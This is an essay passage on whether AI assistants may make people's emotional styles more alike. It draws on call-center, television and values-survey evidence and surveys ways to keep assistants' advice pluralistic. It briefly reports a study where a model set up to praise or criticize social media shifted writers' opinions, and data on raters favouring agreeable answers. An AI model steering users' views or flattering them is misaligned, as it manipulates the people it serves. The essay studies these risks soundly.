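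Companies carried such rules across borders. *Linguistic regulation and interactional reality* examines them in call centers in the United Kingdom, Denmark, Hong Kong and the Philippines. Cameron also cites a study of a bilingual center in Ontario, where the French greetings followed the same pattern as the English ones. Yet people didn't always accept an imported style. A Scottish supermarket stationed a greeter at the door to hand out baskets and urge customers to enjoy their "shopping experience," which staff and customers reportedly found embarrassing. At a chain of Mexican restaurants in the United States, male employees who thought the required goodbye wave was effeminate turned it into something like a salute.

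Warmth could also take on a different meaning when a company required it. In 1998, women who worked at Safeway supermarkets in California complained that male customers mistook the required friendliness for romantic interest. The following year, flight attendants at Cathay Pacific threatened to stop smiling at passengers for one hour of every flight as part of a pay dispute. If employees can withhold smiles to press for better pay, smiling is clearly part of the job, and customers may learn to discount it. People might likewise come to discount a kind message if they assume an AI assistant wrote it.

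These cases show that an organization can make thousands of people display emotion in more similar ways while it pays and monitors them. They provide little evidence that people keep this style once the pay and monitoring stop. Assistants have no comparable power over their users, although an employer could require its staff to use one.

### The language of therapy

Therapeutic vocabulary is a stronger example of a style that reached private life. The sociologist Eva Illouz has traced how psychologists' ways of talking about the self entered American companies in the early twentieth century and also spread through marriage advice and self-help. Therapists, managers, magazines and talk shows all passed the style on, and no single organization set it. Most people were held to it only by the approval of others who had learned to talk the same way.

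Cameron found the same language in customer service. One call center wanted callers to feel that the operator was "there for them." In a 1998 book, the management consultant David Freemantle advised service workers who met a cold customer to convince themselves that the customer was warm and loving underneath. Like Delta's instructors, he was teaching reappraisal to workers rather than therapy patients.

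The psychologist Nick Haslam has described a related change that he calls concept creep. Words such as "trauma," "bullying" and "abuse" have come to cover milder and new kinds of events. Someone who calls a cousin's joke emotional abuse probably expects a different apology from someone who calls it rude, so a wider concept can bring a new norm. But the main evidence for concept creep is about how people use words, and it doesn't establish how much their feelings changed, or whether the new vocabulary caused the change or gave people a way to talk about one that was already happening.

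Naming a hurt, acknowledging the other person's feelings and offering to talk were familiar advice long before ChatGPT. Where therapeutic habits are already common, an assistant would add to an existing trend, and researchers could easily credit it with changes that began decades earlier.

### Television and accents

Against these cases stands a long record of broadcasting having little effect on how people sound. In the view of Chambers, in *Talk the Talk?*, television spreads words and catchphrases, but there is no evidence that it spreads sounds or grammar. He supports this with three observations:

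- African Americans in segregated parts of Philadelphia came to sound less like other Americans, even though many heard up to eight hours a day of standard English on television and in school.
- The habit of ending statements with a rising tone spread through most of the English-speaking world while newsreaders and television characters were not using it.
- A hearing boy named Vincent, whose deaf parents communicated with him by signing, watched television regularly but did not learn to speak from it.

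Chambers's explanation is that television never engages its viewers in dialogue. Linguists still hold this view in the age of TikTok. Robin Dodsworth, who has studied the accent of Raleigh, North Carolina, since 2008, says in *Are regional accents dyin'?* (O'Neill, 2026) that speech depends much more on the people around us than on the voices we hear on social media.

The main exception comes from a study in Glasgow. *Television can also be a factor in language change* (Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues, 2013) examined two pronunciations typical of London. One replaces "th" with "f," so that "think" sounds like "fink." The other replaces the "l" in words such as "milk" with a vowel. Both became more common among young people strongly engaged with *EastEnders*, a soap opera set in London.

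Stuart-Smith's *Bridging the gap(s)* reports that the study sampled 36 adolescents and 12 adults from one working-class district. The best predictor of how people pronounced a sound was its position in the word, followed by local social practices, engagement with *EastEnders*, and, more weakly, contact with friends and relatives in England. According to the University of Glasgow's *Watching television can be a factor in accent change* (2013), viewers had to watch regularly and become emotionally involved with the characters for television to affect their accents.

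The London sounds had also appeared occasionally in Glasgow since the 1950s, decades before *EastEnders* began. Stuart-Smith therefore thinks television speeds up changes already under way rather than starting them. The link with television was clearer when the adolescents read word lists aloud to a researcher than when they chatted with a friend, so they may have been using the sounds partly to show what kind of person they were. They found it very difficult to imitate a character from the show when asked.

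For a third sound, the "v" in "bruvver," the link with television disappeared when the researchers left out one unusually innovative boy. All these links are correlations, and devoted fans may differ from other adolescents in ways the researchers didn't measure.

Accents may also be a poor stand-in for emotional style. Cameron notes that call centers did not normally regulate accents, so an operator could keep a Scottish accent while the company standardized the warmth in her voice. Sayers (2014) describes a distinction between changes speakers can take "off the shelf," such as catchphrases and a few simple sounds, and changes that require long contact with other speakers, such as a shift in a whole vowel system. Emotional habits probably include both kinds. People can pick up a phrase like "that must have been hard" from a screen, but learning when an aunt would rather nobody mentioned her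 trouble takes years among people who know her.

### Values that grew apart

Between 1981 and 2022, countries' answers to the World Values Survey moved further apart on 27 of the 40 values questions asked in every round. The survey covered 406,185 people in 76 countries. If shared media made whole cultures alike, we would expect answers to have converged over these decades.

Countries' answers diverged most on tolerance and self-expression. The standard deviation of countries' average answers grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who chose obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. But neighboring countries tended to become more alike.

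The widening also appears among the 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, so it doesn't depend on which countries joined the survey later. Values in these countries were further apart in both later decades than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. The divergence had therefore at least slowed by the time social media became common. Disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend.

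This counts against the idea that a shared source must make cultures converge. But the survey asked about values, not about how people show or manage emotion, and it did not measure what anyone watched. Without global films and television, countries might have moved even further apart. The whole world also did not watch the same programs, since some governments restricted foreign media and audiences often preferred programs from their own country or region.

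*When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) points out that a popular assistant is a more concentrated source than even mass media, which usually draw on many different writers and speakers.

### How assistants differ from these sources

Four features of assistants could make the older results a poor guide. The table compares them with a television drama and a call-center script.

| Feature | Television drama | Call-center script | Assistant |
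|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way conversation | No | Yes, within a fixed routine | Yes |
| Private disclosure | No | A little, about the customer's problem | Yes, if the user wants to |
| Adaptation to the person | No | Limited | Extensive |
| Drafting of a person's own words | No | Yes, for the worker | Yes, for anyone who asks |

Chambers attributes television's small effect on accent to the lack of two-way conversation. People do converse with AI assistants, and this difference most directly weakens the accent result as evidence about them. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) used real transcripts in eight languages to test whether people adjust their wording to ChatGPT during a conversation. The score is how often people use a type of word just after their partner has used it, minus how often they use it overall. For example, someone who uses a negative word such as "not" in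 30% of all replies, but in 38% of replies to messages that contain one, scores 0.08.

English-speaking users seem to adjust their wording to ChatGPT about as much as they would to a person, which they cannot do with a newsreader. For common function words, such as pronouns and prepositions, users scored 0.035 with ChatGPT, while people talking to other people scored 0.036 in everyday dialogues and about 0.02 in technical support chats. Scores for nouns were also similar, at 0.141 with ChatGPT and between 0.104 and 0.132 with people.

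However, the transcripts come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and an adjustment people make during a conversation may end when the conversation does. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) also cites an experiment on spoken dialogue in which people copied a partner's sentence structures less when they believed the partner was artificial. *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (Székely, Miniota and Hejná, 2025) argues that talking to AI could influence speech more than television does, but notes that most studies never test whether people's ordinary speech changes afterward. The study of the picture game, in which people kept a chatbot's words, tracked them for only a few minutes. The fact that people converse with assistants is a good reason to doubt that assistants will have as little effect as television, but it doesn't show that their effect will be large or lasting.

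Confiding in an assistant may influence people more than television in some ways and less in others. In Glasgow, the link with television depended on emotional involvement, and someone who confides in an assistant every night may be more involved with it than viewers are with a soap opera. Unlike a television character, the assistant also responds to that person's own trouble. But the strongest social influence in Glasgow came from peers, and friends don't hear these private conversations, so they can't admire or copy the way of talking in them. Most users rarely confide in assistants, so the older finding that mere exposure does little may still hold for them.

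The older results carry more weight where an assistant adapts its style to its users. Blevins found that ChatGPT moved toward its users about twice as much as they moved toward it in function words, and more than three times as much in nouns. An assistant that picks up a user's way of speaking has less influence on it than a broadcaster who speaks to everyone the same way. But Blevins measured only function words and nouns, not the advice an assistant gives about feelings.

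Television offers no precedent for an assistant that drafts people's messages. The retired teacher in Osaka could have watched American families talk through their quarrels on television for forty years and still sent her cousin a cool note, because she wrote it herself. If an assistant drafts the note, her cousin encounters the assistant's style in a message from a relative. Linguists consider this kind of personal contact far more influential than broadcasting.

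Call-center scripts are the closer comparison, and they suggest that people can use someone else's emotional words every working day without coming to see them as their own. Much also depends on enforcement, because operators had to follow the script, while the teacher can delete the draft. But she chose to ask for it, and people may resent a style less when no supervisor imposes it.

None of the four features gives much reason to dismiss the divergence in values. They make it easier for an assistant to influence how people word a message, but people who use the same wording can still disagree about what is right. A father in Lahore and a father in Perth could send their sons the same gentle draft about a broken curfew, and the first might still think a good son obeys while the second hopes his son will learn to decide for himself.

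## Whether convergence would be a loss

Measurements could show that people's emotional habits were becoming more alike, but they couldn't settle on their own whether this was bad. On the earlier scale from 1 to 6, people at 1 might be content to keep their feelings private, or they might be afraid of ridicule. If the ridicule stopped and those who had feared it moved to 3, variance would fall and few people would regret it. Most of what follows is therefore argument, and the evidence behind it concerns language, opinions, religious advice and grief more often than everyday emotion.

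The best-known argument for protecting variety is in the opinion paper that Sourati and colleagues published in March 2026. They argue that groups solve problems better when their members think differently, and that people who rely on the same few models will have fewer differences to contribute. One of their examples is the wisdom of crowds, in which many people's guesses average out to a good estimate. A simple identity explains why variety helps:

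squared error of the average guess = average squared error of the guesses − variance of the guesses

Suppose the right answer is 10 and two people guess 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10, and the variance of their guesses is 9. The average guess, 11, has a squared error of 1, which is the difference between 10 and 9. If their guesses had been identical and just as inaccurate, averaging would not have helped.

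This argument assumes that there is a right answer and that people's responses can be combined, but often neither is true of emotion. If one relative sulks and another shouts, the family can't average the two reactions. The argument applies better when relatives face a practical problem together, such as caring for a dying parent, because an anxious daughter may notice a danger that her calm brother misses. Sourati and colleagues discuss variety in language, perspective and reasoning, but not in emotion. The case against emotional convergence must therefore rest mainly on other harms.

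### Four possible harms

People whose norms differ from an assistant's default could get bad advice. This argument assumes that good advice depends on a person's norms, that assistants often miss those norms, and that people follow the advice anyway. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), one participant said that non-Asian therapists can find it hard to grasp feeling responsible for one's family. *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (2026) similarly says that local ways of describing distress don't fit neatly into Western psychiatric categories.

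Assistants also tend to leave out religion, which many people rely on in hard times. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models 150 questions about topics such as forgiveness, marriage and loss. Only about 8% of the answers mentioned religion. This figure exaggerates the general pattern, because the researchers chose the 150 questions from a pool of 343 for having the largest gaps between the models' answers and what Americans expected.

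Users can often fix the problem by telling the assistant about their background. In *JaleesBench*, Kadous and Olsen (2026) had two AI judges rate how good an influence a model's advice would be on a Muslim user, from −1 to 1, using a classical collection of Islamic teachings as the standard. GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 with no information about the user's faith and 0.73 when told the user was a practicing Muslim. But users have to realize that their background matters, and telling an assistant about it doesn't change how other people see them. If most of a woman's colleagues come to write long, warm condolences, they may take her two-line note as cold. She could end the misunderstanding by writing as they do, but then the burden of ending it would fall on her alone.

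A second worry is that language would lose signals that clinicians and relatives rely on. This worry holds only if unusual wording carries information, assistants remove that wording, and nothing else conveys the same information. Sourati and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's disease, whose early signs can include clipped sentences, repetition and misspellings. If an assistant tidies all of a woman's emails, her son may not notice that her writing has changed.

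That example concerns mental decline, and nobody has shown that edited text has delayed a diagnosis. Doctors can also examine patients directly. The clues to personality that editing removes were mostly weak already. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that losing such clues also has a benefit, since others can use them to monitor or discriminate against people. Relatives may be worse off than clinicians because they have no test to use instead. They could learn new signals, such as treating a clumsy note as a sign that someone wrote it personally, but this would take time and involve some misunderstandings.

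Convergence could also leave groups with fewer ways of coping, if a response disappears once nobody practices it. That would be a loss if different troubles call for different responses. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that rare behavior can show others how to adapt to new situations, and that people who encounter too little variety become less able to interpret their own experiences.

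But groups can become more alike while each person gains options. Suppose one village copes with loss only by talking and another only by working. If both learn to do both, the villages become more alike, but each villager has two ways of coping instead of one. Burton, Yan and colleagues (2012) studied this kind of range within a person in *Coping Flexibility and Complicated Grief*, assessing how well people in the United States and Hong Kong could both process a death and look beyond it. The argument is therefore strong only if an assistant's way of coping replaces the others rather than adding to them.

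The last of the four concerns is power. A few companies set defaults that influence how people feel, and the people affected had no say in them. Sourati and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with a model that researchers had set up to praise or criticize it. The writers tended to adopt the view it was set up to express, and their own opinions shifted in a later survey. The experiment was about opinions, but a company might influence feelings in a similar way.

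Parents, churches and employers also shape people's feelings without asking, and an assistant's users can at least switch to a competitor, though switching helps less if the competitor gives much the same advice. The concern about power doesn't depend on homogenization, because a company could make every user angrier by the same amount without making them more alike.

### Reasons to welcome it

Emotional styles that add variety can harm the people who have them. A widower who can't bring himself to mention his wife adds to the range of emotional styles, but that is no reason for him to stay silent. If assistants made it less shameful to admit distress, or taught people to calm down before answering an insult, many lives would improve and people would become more alike. Kumar and colleagues' coaching experiment suggests that an AI system can teach people to comfort others better in a single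 session.

Shared habits also help people understand one another. Sourati and colleagues accept that too much diversity can hinder communication and coordination, and that a standard language can reduce bias against speakers of nonstandard dialects. A nurse whose patients come from many countries might miss the pain of a man who has learned not to show it. If he learned to say how much it hurt, he would get help sooner. Training the nurse would help too, but she can't learn every family's habits.

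Emotional norms have always changed, often for reasons that people now welcome. Few would want soldiers to go back to hiding their fear because their great-grandfathers did. A developer who tried to protect a culture's existing norms would also have to decide what they are, and could easily end up with a caricature. Sourati and colleagues describe a similar caricature, produced when a model was asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision. The answer began with a warning that the speaker might not be able to "visually observe the nuances" of the border.

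Even a respected text can't settle what a group's norms are. The collection that Kadous and Olsen used condemns wailing over the dead, but a Muslim family might include aunts who expect to wail and a nephew who objects. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), which discusses the Hakka language and culture, argues that no single evaluator can decide what is authentic and that communities should have a say. Giving communities a say is better than leaving the decision to a company, but community leaders may not speak for the people who most want to break with custom. An assistant that gave the nephew only his aunts' view would favor them in the family's disagreement.

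Many users may like the default. The retired teacher in Osaka might be relieved to tell her cousin plainly that the joke hurt, and it would be condescending to steer her back toward reserved thank-you notes. Her preference deserves a lot of weight, but it isn't decisive because using an assistant can change what people prefer. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that good experiences with AI support lead people to turn to AI more and to other people less.

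### A young man who learns to name his grief

Imagine a 22-year-old man whose father died in the spring. His family doesn't talk about it. In the autumn he asks an assistant why he is always tired and keeps snapping at his girlfriend, and it suggests that he may be grieving. That seems right to him. A week later he tells his mother that he misses his father, which nobody in the house has said aloud.

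*The relationship between social acknowledgment and prolonged grief symptoms* supports the hopeful reading of this story, noting that where people avoid talking about death, mourners may feel that others don't acknowledge their loss and may be unable to share it. The young man has gained a way to ask for company. He may have become more like young men elsewhere, but his family is now more varied because he talks about grief and the others don't.

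The story could also go badly. Perhaps his mother has cooked his father's favorite meal every Sunday since the funeral, as her way of talking about him. If the young man learns to see only spoken grief as real, he may decide that she is avoiding her feelings and fail to see that the meals express them. An assistant that is available to discuss his father at two in the morning could also keep him focused on the loss for too long. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) describes the dual-process model of grief, in which healthy mourners move back and forth between facing the loss and rebuilding their lives, and getting stuck in either raises the risk of lasting trouble.

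On balance, the change looks good for him. He asked for help, he can judge whether the word fits, and he can stop using it. He mostly risks losing his understanding of his mother, but he can keep it if the assistant asks how his family remembers his father before encouraging him to speak.

### A community whose mourning comes to look unhealthy

In a hypothetical town, a widow mourns for three years. She wears dark clothes, speaks to her late husband at a household altar, and sometimes sees him in dreams. Her neighbors join her for the anniversary rites. Then younger relatives ask AI assistants whether this is normal, and the assistants gently recommend that she process her loss, perhaps with a therapist.

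Real mourning customs vary at least this much. *Mobile-Based Ecological Momentary Interventions for Grief in China and Switzerland* contrasts the German mourning year with Chinese traditions that expect up to three years for a parent or child. *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder* cites research in which dreams and hallucinations of the dead were a crucial part of normal grief for Cambodian refugees, while Western clinicians often see these as signs of illness. In Teachers College's *Good Grief*, the psychologist George Bonanno says that for Chinese mourners, dealing with a loss "was not about a psychological experience." Families burned paper houses, cars and money to provide for the dead, with whom they still had a relationship.

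Some evidence suggests that assistants lean toward therapy. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) described an ordinary case of grief, three weeks after the death of a spouse, to 41 models. The models recommended supportive psychotherapy in 54% of the answers, though half of the prompts behind that figure asked specifically about therapy. When 29 of the models rated the options from −3 to 3, supportive therapy averaged 2.8 and no therapy 1.8. But of the 246 answers that mentioned treatment for complicated grief, 211 said that it wasn't needed yet or would be needed only if the grief persisted. All the prompts were in American English, so the study can't show what the widow's relatives would hear.

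Writing to an AI assistant in another language may not be enough to bring local customs into its answers. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Claude's answers in six languages to a question about how to honor an elderly relative who had died. The Romanian answers never named the Orthodox memorial service or the foods and alms that go with it, though they put more emphasis than the German answers on telling the community and on the dead person's faith.

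The advice to process a loss may not even suit Americans. In a study that followed people in China and the United States who had lost a spouse or child, Americans who processed their grief more tended to be worse off in the long run, as did those who deliberately avoided their grief. People who were struggling may have had more to process, but the result gives little reason for assistants to treat processing as the healthy standard.

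A change in the town's norms could also change who counts as ill. Under the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, grief counts as a disorder only if it lasts well beyond what the person's own culture expects. Suppose the widow is in her second year of mourning and her grief is still intense enough to disrupt her life. This is within the norm if the town expects three years of mourning, but if that expectation shrinks to one year, she could qualify for a diagnosis although nothing about her has changed.

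*Don't go reading my emotions* (2025) calls the worst version of this "emotional imperialism", in which a dominant group imposes its emotional norms on a marginalized one and treats that group's own norms as deviant and inferior. "Imposes" may be too strong a word for an assistant's suggestions, but the relatives could come to see the widow as unwell without anyone forcing them to.

Some people in the town would gain. Another widow, for example, may be tired of dark clothes after six months and glad of a reason to stop wearing them. Western knowledge about grief also has some use elsewhere, since people in Bali recognized all the Western symptoms of prolonged grief as familiar feelings. But one widow's choice affects the other's, because a widow can give up a mourning custom on her own but needs neighbors who come to the rites and know what to do if she wants to keep it. The young man added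 a habit that he could practice by himself, whereas the first widow could lose her custom because other people stopped observing it.

### What makes convergence harmful

The changes in these cases are concerning because people don't choose or notice them, they are hard to reverse, and their burden falls mostly on minorities. These four features describe how a change happens and whom it burdens, so whether it leaves people better off has to be judged separately. A decline in the shaming of mourners, for example, could have all four and still be good. But the people affected by a change with these features had little chance to accept or refuse it.

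| Feature | The young man | The mourning town |
|---|---|---|
| Unchosen | He asked for help | The widow asked for nothing |
| Unnoticed | He knows that he has started talking differently | Each suggestion looks like ordinary health advice |
| Hard to reverse | He can stop | The rites need people who remember them |
| Borne mostly by minorities | Depends on his family's background | Yes, if the town has little influence on the default |

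People rarely choose their first emotional norms, so an unchosen change in those norms isn't necessarily wrong, though it is more troubling if the person would have refused it. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* reports that emotional support often arises while people use an assistant for something else, so a man who wants help with a eulogy may also get advice on how to grieve. Sourati expects even people who avoid assistants to feel pressure to talk like those around them, as Grimmett reports in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*.

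People who notice a change can resist it, as some speakers apparently did with "delve," but hardly anyone in the picture game noticed the chatbot's choice of words. Whether a change can be reversed depends on what was lost. Yalda Daryani, a doctoral student in social psychology quoted in USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, says that lost languages, traditions and ways of thinking can't be recovered. That may be too pessimistic about rites that people have written down, though a neighbor can't learn from a written rite when to sit quietly with a widow.

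Rios-Sialer argues that homogenization harms minorities and also impoverishes everyone else. In the tug-of-war model, the group furthest from the assistant's style has to change the most. "Minority" here has to mean any group with little influence over the assistant's default style, whatever its size. A language with a hundred million speakers can still make up little of the training text, and few of the people who rate the answers may speak it.

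## Designing assistants that leave emotional variety intact

People whose emotional habits differ from an assistant's default style have little say over that style, but the companies that set it could build assistants differently. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from surveys of values and ratings of general conversations. Only a few studies examine advice about relationships or replies to distress.

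### Three kinds of pluralism and one lost job

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways an AI system can be pluralistic, meaning able to represent people with different values. Suppose a man tells an assistant that he lost his job today and feels sick about it.

- An Overton pluralistic assistant sets out the whole range of reasonable responses. It might tell him that some people in his position want to talk, some want a plan for the rent, and some would rather pray or tell nobody until they have slept.
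- A steerable assistant reliably takes on a particular perspective or manner. If he adds that he wants no sympathy, it goes straight to the rent.
- A distributionally pluralistic assistant gives each kind of reply as often as a chosen population would. If half of that population would console him, 30% would advise him and 20% would try to make him laugh, its replies to many such messages follow the same proportions.

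Listing options, steering the assistant, and matching a population can all go wrong. A man in shock may find a list of options cold, and the list can give a fringe idea as much weight as a sensible one. Steering requires someone to choose the direction, and a broad label such as a nationality can reduce people to a stereotype. It is also unclear which population a general-purpose assistant should match.

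Matching a population can also serve individuals badly. Suppose 50% of people want consolation, 30% want advice and 20% want jokes. An assistant that picks its replies at random in those proportions gives people what they want 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), while one that always consoles does so 50% of the time. Steering looks more promising for emotional support, but it depends on knowing what each person wants.

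### Telling the model where the user comes from

The easiest way to steer a model toward a culture is cultural prompting, which means adding a line that names the culture or gives the model a persona from it. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries on several cultural dimensions. Naming the country reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models, but the effect varied by country. The total distance to the United States, already the smallest, fell by about 13%, while the distance to Iran rose by about 4%.

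One reason is that a prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) notes that such prompts therefore work less well for cultures with little text online. *CULEMO* (2025), which tested prompts such as "You live in" followed by a country's name, found the same weakness in models' predictions of emotion. Eren (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, often improved on handwritten prompts by using software to search for better wording, but better wording can't supply information the model never learned.

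Knowing someone's culture also isn't enough to predict what that person would do. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), adding personas brought two models closer to people's answers on one measure and moved four further away. Models matched people's judgments about the norm more easily than they matched people's personal choices. A model might correctly describe people in Osaka as often avoiding open complaint and still be wrong about what one retired teacher there wants to tell her cousin.

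*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) tested the advice eight models gave on 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum. In one condition, the models received and answered each question in one of 12 other languages. In another, they answered in English while playing a native speaker of that language. In a separate task, they had to recommend confronting the other person, withdrawing, or redirecting the conflict, for example through mediation or compromise.

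| How the model received the question | Confront | Redirect | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English, without a persona | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| In English, as a native speaker of another language | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| In the other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

Adding the persona shifted the advice away from confrontation only about a third as much as changing the language did. The persona's written advice used more friendly and social words, but it addressed the other person's feelings less and gave fewer concrete steps. A developer who checked only for warm vocabulary could mistake this for an improvement. Won and Hu did not compare the advice with what real speakers would say, so we don't know which version suits those speakers better.

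Replying in the user's language isn't a dependable solution either. The models that answered Salvador's survey matched Latin Americans' answers more closely when responding in English than in Spanish. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) found that using local languages partly improved how well models reflected the way depression appears in different cultures, but the models still ranked symptoms in much the same order for every culture.

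### Who rates the answers, and what they can choose from

Developers can also train a model on the preferences of a wider range of people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links ratings of models' answers to profiles of 1,500 people from around the world, all of them English speakers.

Varied raters can't teach a model much if the answers they choose from are alike. If every draft of the note to the cousin names the hurt, the teacher in Osaka can't show that she would have left it out. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, raters rarely get the chance to choose it.

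A survey asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India which they preferred among handpicked answers that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

To solve this, the researchers asked one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with at least one answer reflecting traditional values rose from 15% to 60%. Models trained on the more varied sets also learned a chosen value much better. An AI judge both picked the preferred answers and scored the trained models, so the result shows that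 models can learn such preferences but doesn't show whether users would be happier.

The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Its raters seem to reward agreement less than others do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in an older Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the difference grew to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while raters in Community Alignment preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points.

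How a company collects ratings could therefore affect how readily its assistant takes an angry cousin's side. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the raters' countries may not explain the gap. If the company pools all the ratings to train a single default, that default may be fairer, but everyone will still get the same one.

### Making the answers themselves more varied

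Adding randomness to a model's word choice is the simplest way to vary its answers, but it adds no information about what suits the user. When Qwen's survey answers became more varied, they moved further from people's answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also found that more randomness didn't reliably widen the range of values. An assistant could suggest a groveling apology to the bus driver in Naples one day and a legal threat the next, without either sounding like something his family would say.

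Other methods prompt a model directly for variety. In verbalized sampling, a model writes several answers with a probability for each, and software picks one according to those probabilities. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), training favors typical answers because raters tend to prefer familiar text, and verbalized sampling can recover some of the less typical ones. But in tests for *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for many answers. Developers can also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that trains on varied valid answers and another that keeps rare answers if they are good.

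Evidence conflicts on whether training on people's survey answers restores variety. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models on answers from 14 countries to the World Values Survey. Training brought all six closer to people's answers on average but made their answers for different countries more alike. On a diversity measure where people scored 37.9, the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterward. They had learned to give the majority's answer or pick the middle of the response scale.

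Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, got a more hopeful result with four small models and three surveys, including the same one. They measured how often two answers to the same prompt match. In three of the models, this initially happened 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as among people. With enough training data, all four models came close to the human rate.

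Both results can be right. The models in *Aligned but Flattened* learned from only 20 people per country, and more data might have helped. The studies also measured different things. A model's answers could vary as much as people's do overall, yet the mix could be the same for every country. A developer would have to check both the overall variety and whether the answers for each country match those of its people. For emotional style, that would require a large record of how people in many places comfort one another, which is harder to collect than questionnaire answers.

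Developers could build a separate model for each region instead of fitting every culture into one system. *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes a support model based on Ubuntu, an African philosophy of understanding people through their community. The evaluation, which included no real users, found that the model used simple, supportive language and addressed spiritual life and bodily sensations.

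Some participants in *The Typing Cure* (2024) felt that chatbots gave them translated versions of stereotypically American advice. They found this unhelpful in moments of need, but sometimes welcome on subjects that were stigmatized in their own culture. A regional model might serve them better in moments of need but worse on stigmatized subjects. It could also make people within a region more alike by giving them all the same source of advice.

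### Learning from the individual

Personalization adapts an assistant to one person instead of a group. The largest test with real users is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated answers for PRISM two years earlier. Each talked with four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. One was unchanged, another had learned from everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, a third had also adapted to that person's own ratings, and the fourth received a written profile of the person.

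| Version | Chosen as the best first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the unchanged model | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the person's ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Unchanged | 22.0% | | |
| Given a written profile | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the improvement came from training on many people's ratings; adapting to the individual added only about 1.5 points. The written profile, which resembles what commercial assistants typically use, made people like the model less, largely because it led to shorter replies. People's preferences followed the same pattern when they talked about their emotional well-being. Using a much larger Llama model with the profile for some participants made little difference.

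An assistant could learn how a user greets, complains and apologizes from messages she wrote alone, then draft new ones in the same style. *PRISM-X* tested ratings and profiles, not this method, but some problems are easy to foresee. If the samples include the assistant's earlier drafts, it will learn its own style along with hers. Her emails to her boss are a poor guide to how she writes to her cousin. Some people also ask for help because they want to change how they write.

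### How much adaptation would preserve

The tug-of-war model gives a rough idea of what adaptation could achieve. With an assistant's pull of 0.05 and a fixed local pull of 0.20, two cultures with norms of 2 and 4 kept 80% of the gap between them. If the assistant, whose own style is 5, moves halfway toward each culture's norm, it uses a style of 3.5 with the reserved culture and 4.5 with the expressive one. The cultures then settle at 2.3 and 4.1, so they keep 1.8 of the original 2 points, or 90%.

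If the local norm follows current behavior, however, adaptation only slows the convergence. After 20 rounds, the gap is about 1.2 points instead of 0.72 and is still shrinking.

It also matters whether the assistant adapts to a country or to a person. Suppose 5% of the variance in expressiveness lies between countries, about what the survey of 37 countries suggests, and each person is pulled back toward a fixed norm of their own. The table shows how much variance would remain in each case.

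| What the assistant moves halfway toward | Variance kept between countries | Variance kept within countries | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| The country's average | 81% | 64% | 65% |
| The person's own norm | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Adapting an assistant to its users' nationalities protects the emotional differences between countries but does almost nothing to preserve emotional variety overall. Developers would preserve far more of that variety if the assistant learned how each user writes, whether a woman in Osaka or anyone else, than if it learned about each user's country.

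### Choices that need no guess about culture

The assistant could ask what the person wants, for example by offering the man who lost his job a choice between comfort, advice and company. Company might mean talking about football for half an hour, which is the nearest an assistant can come to the aunt who sits in the kitchen and doesn't mention the trouble.

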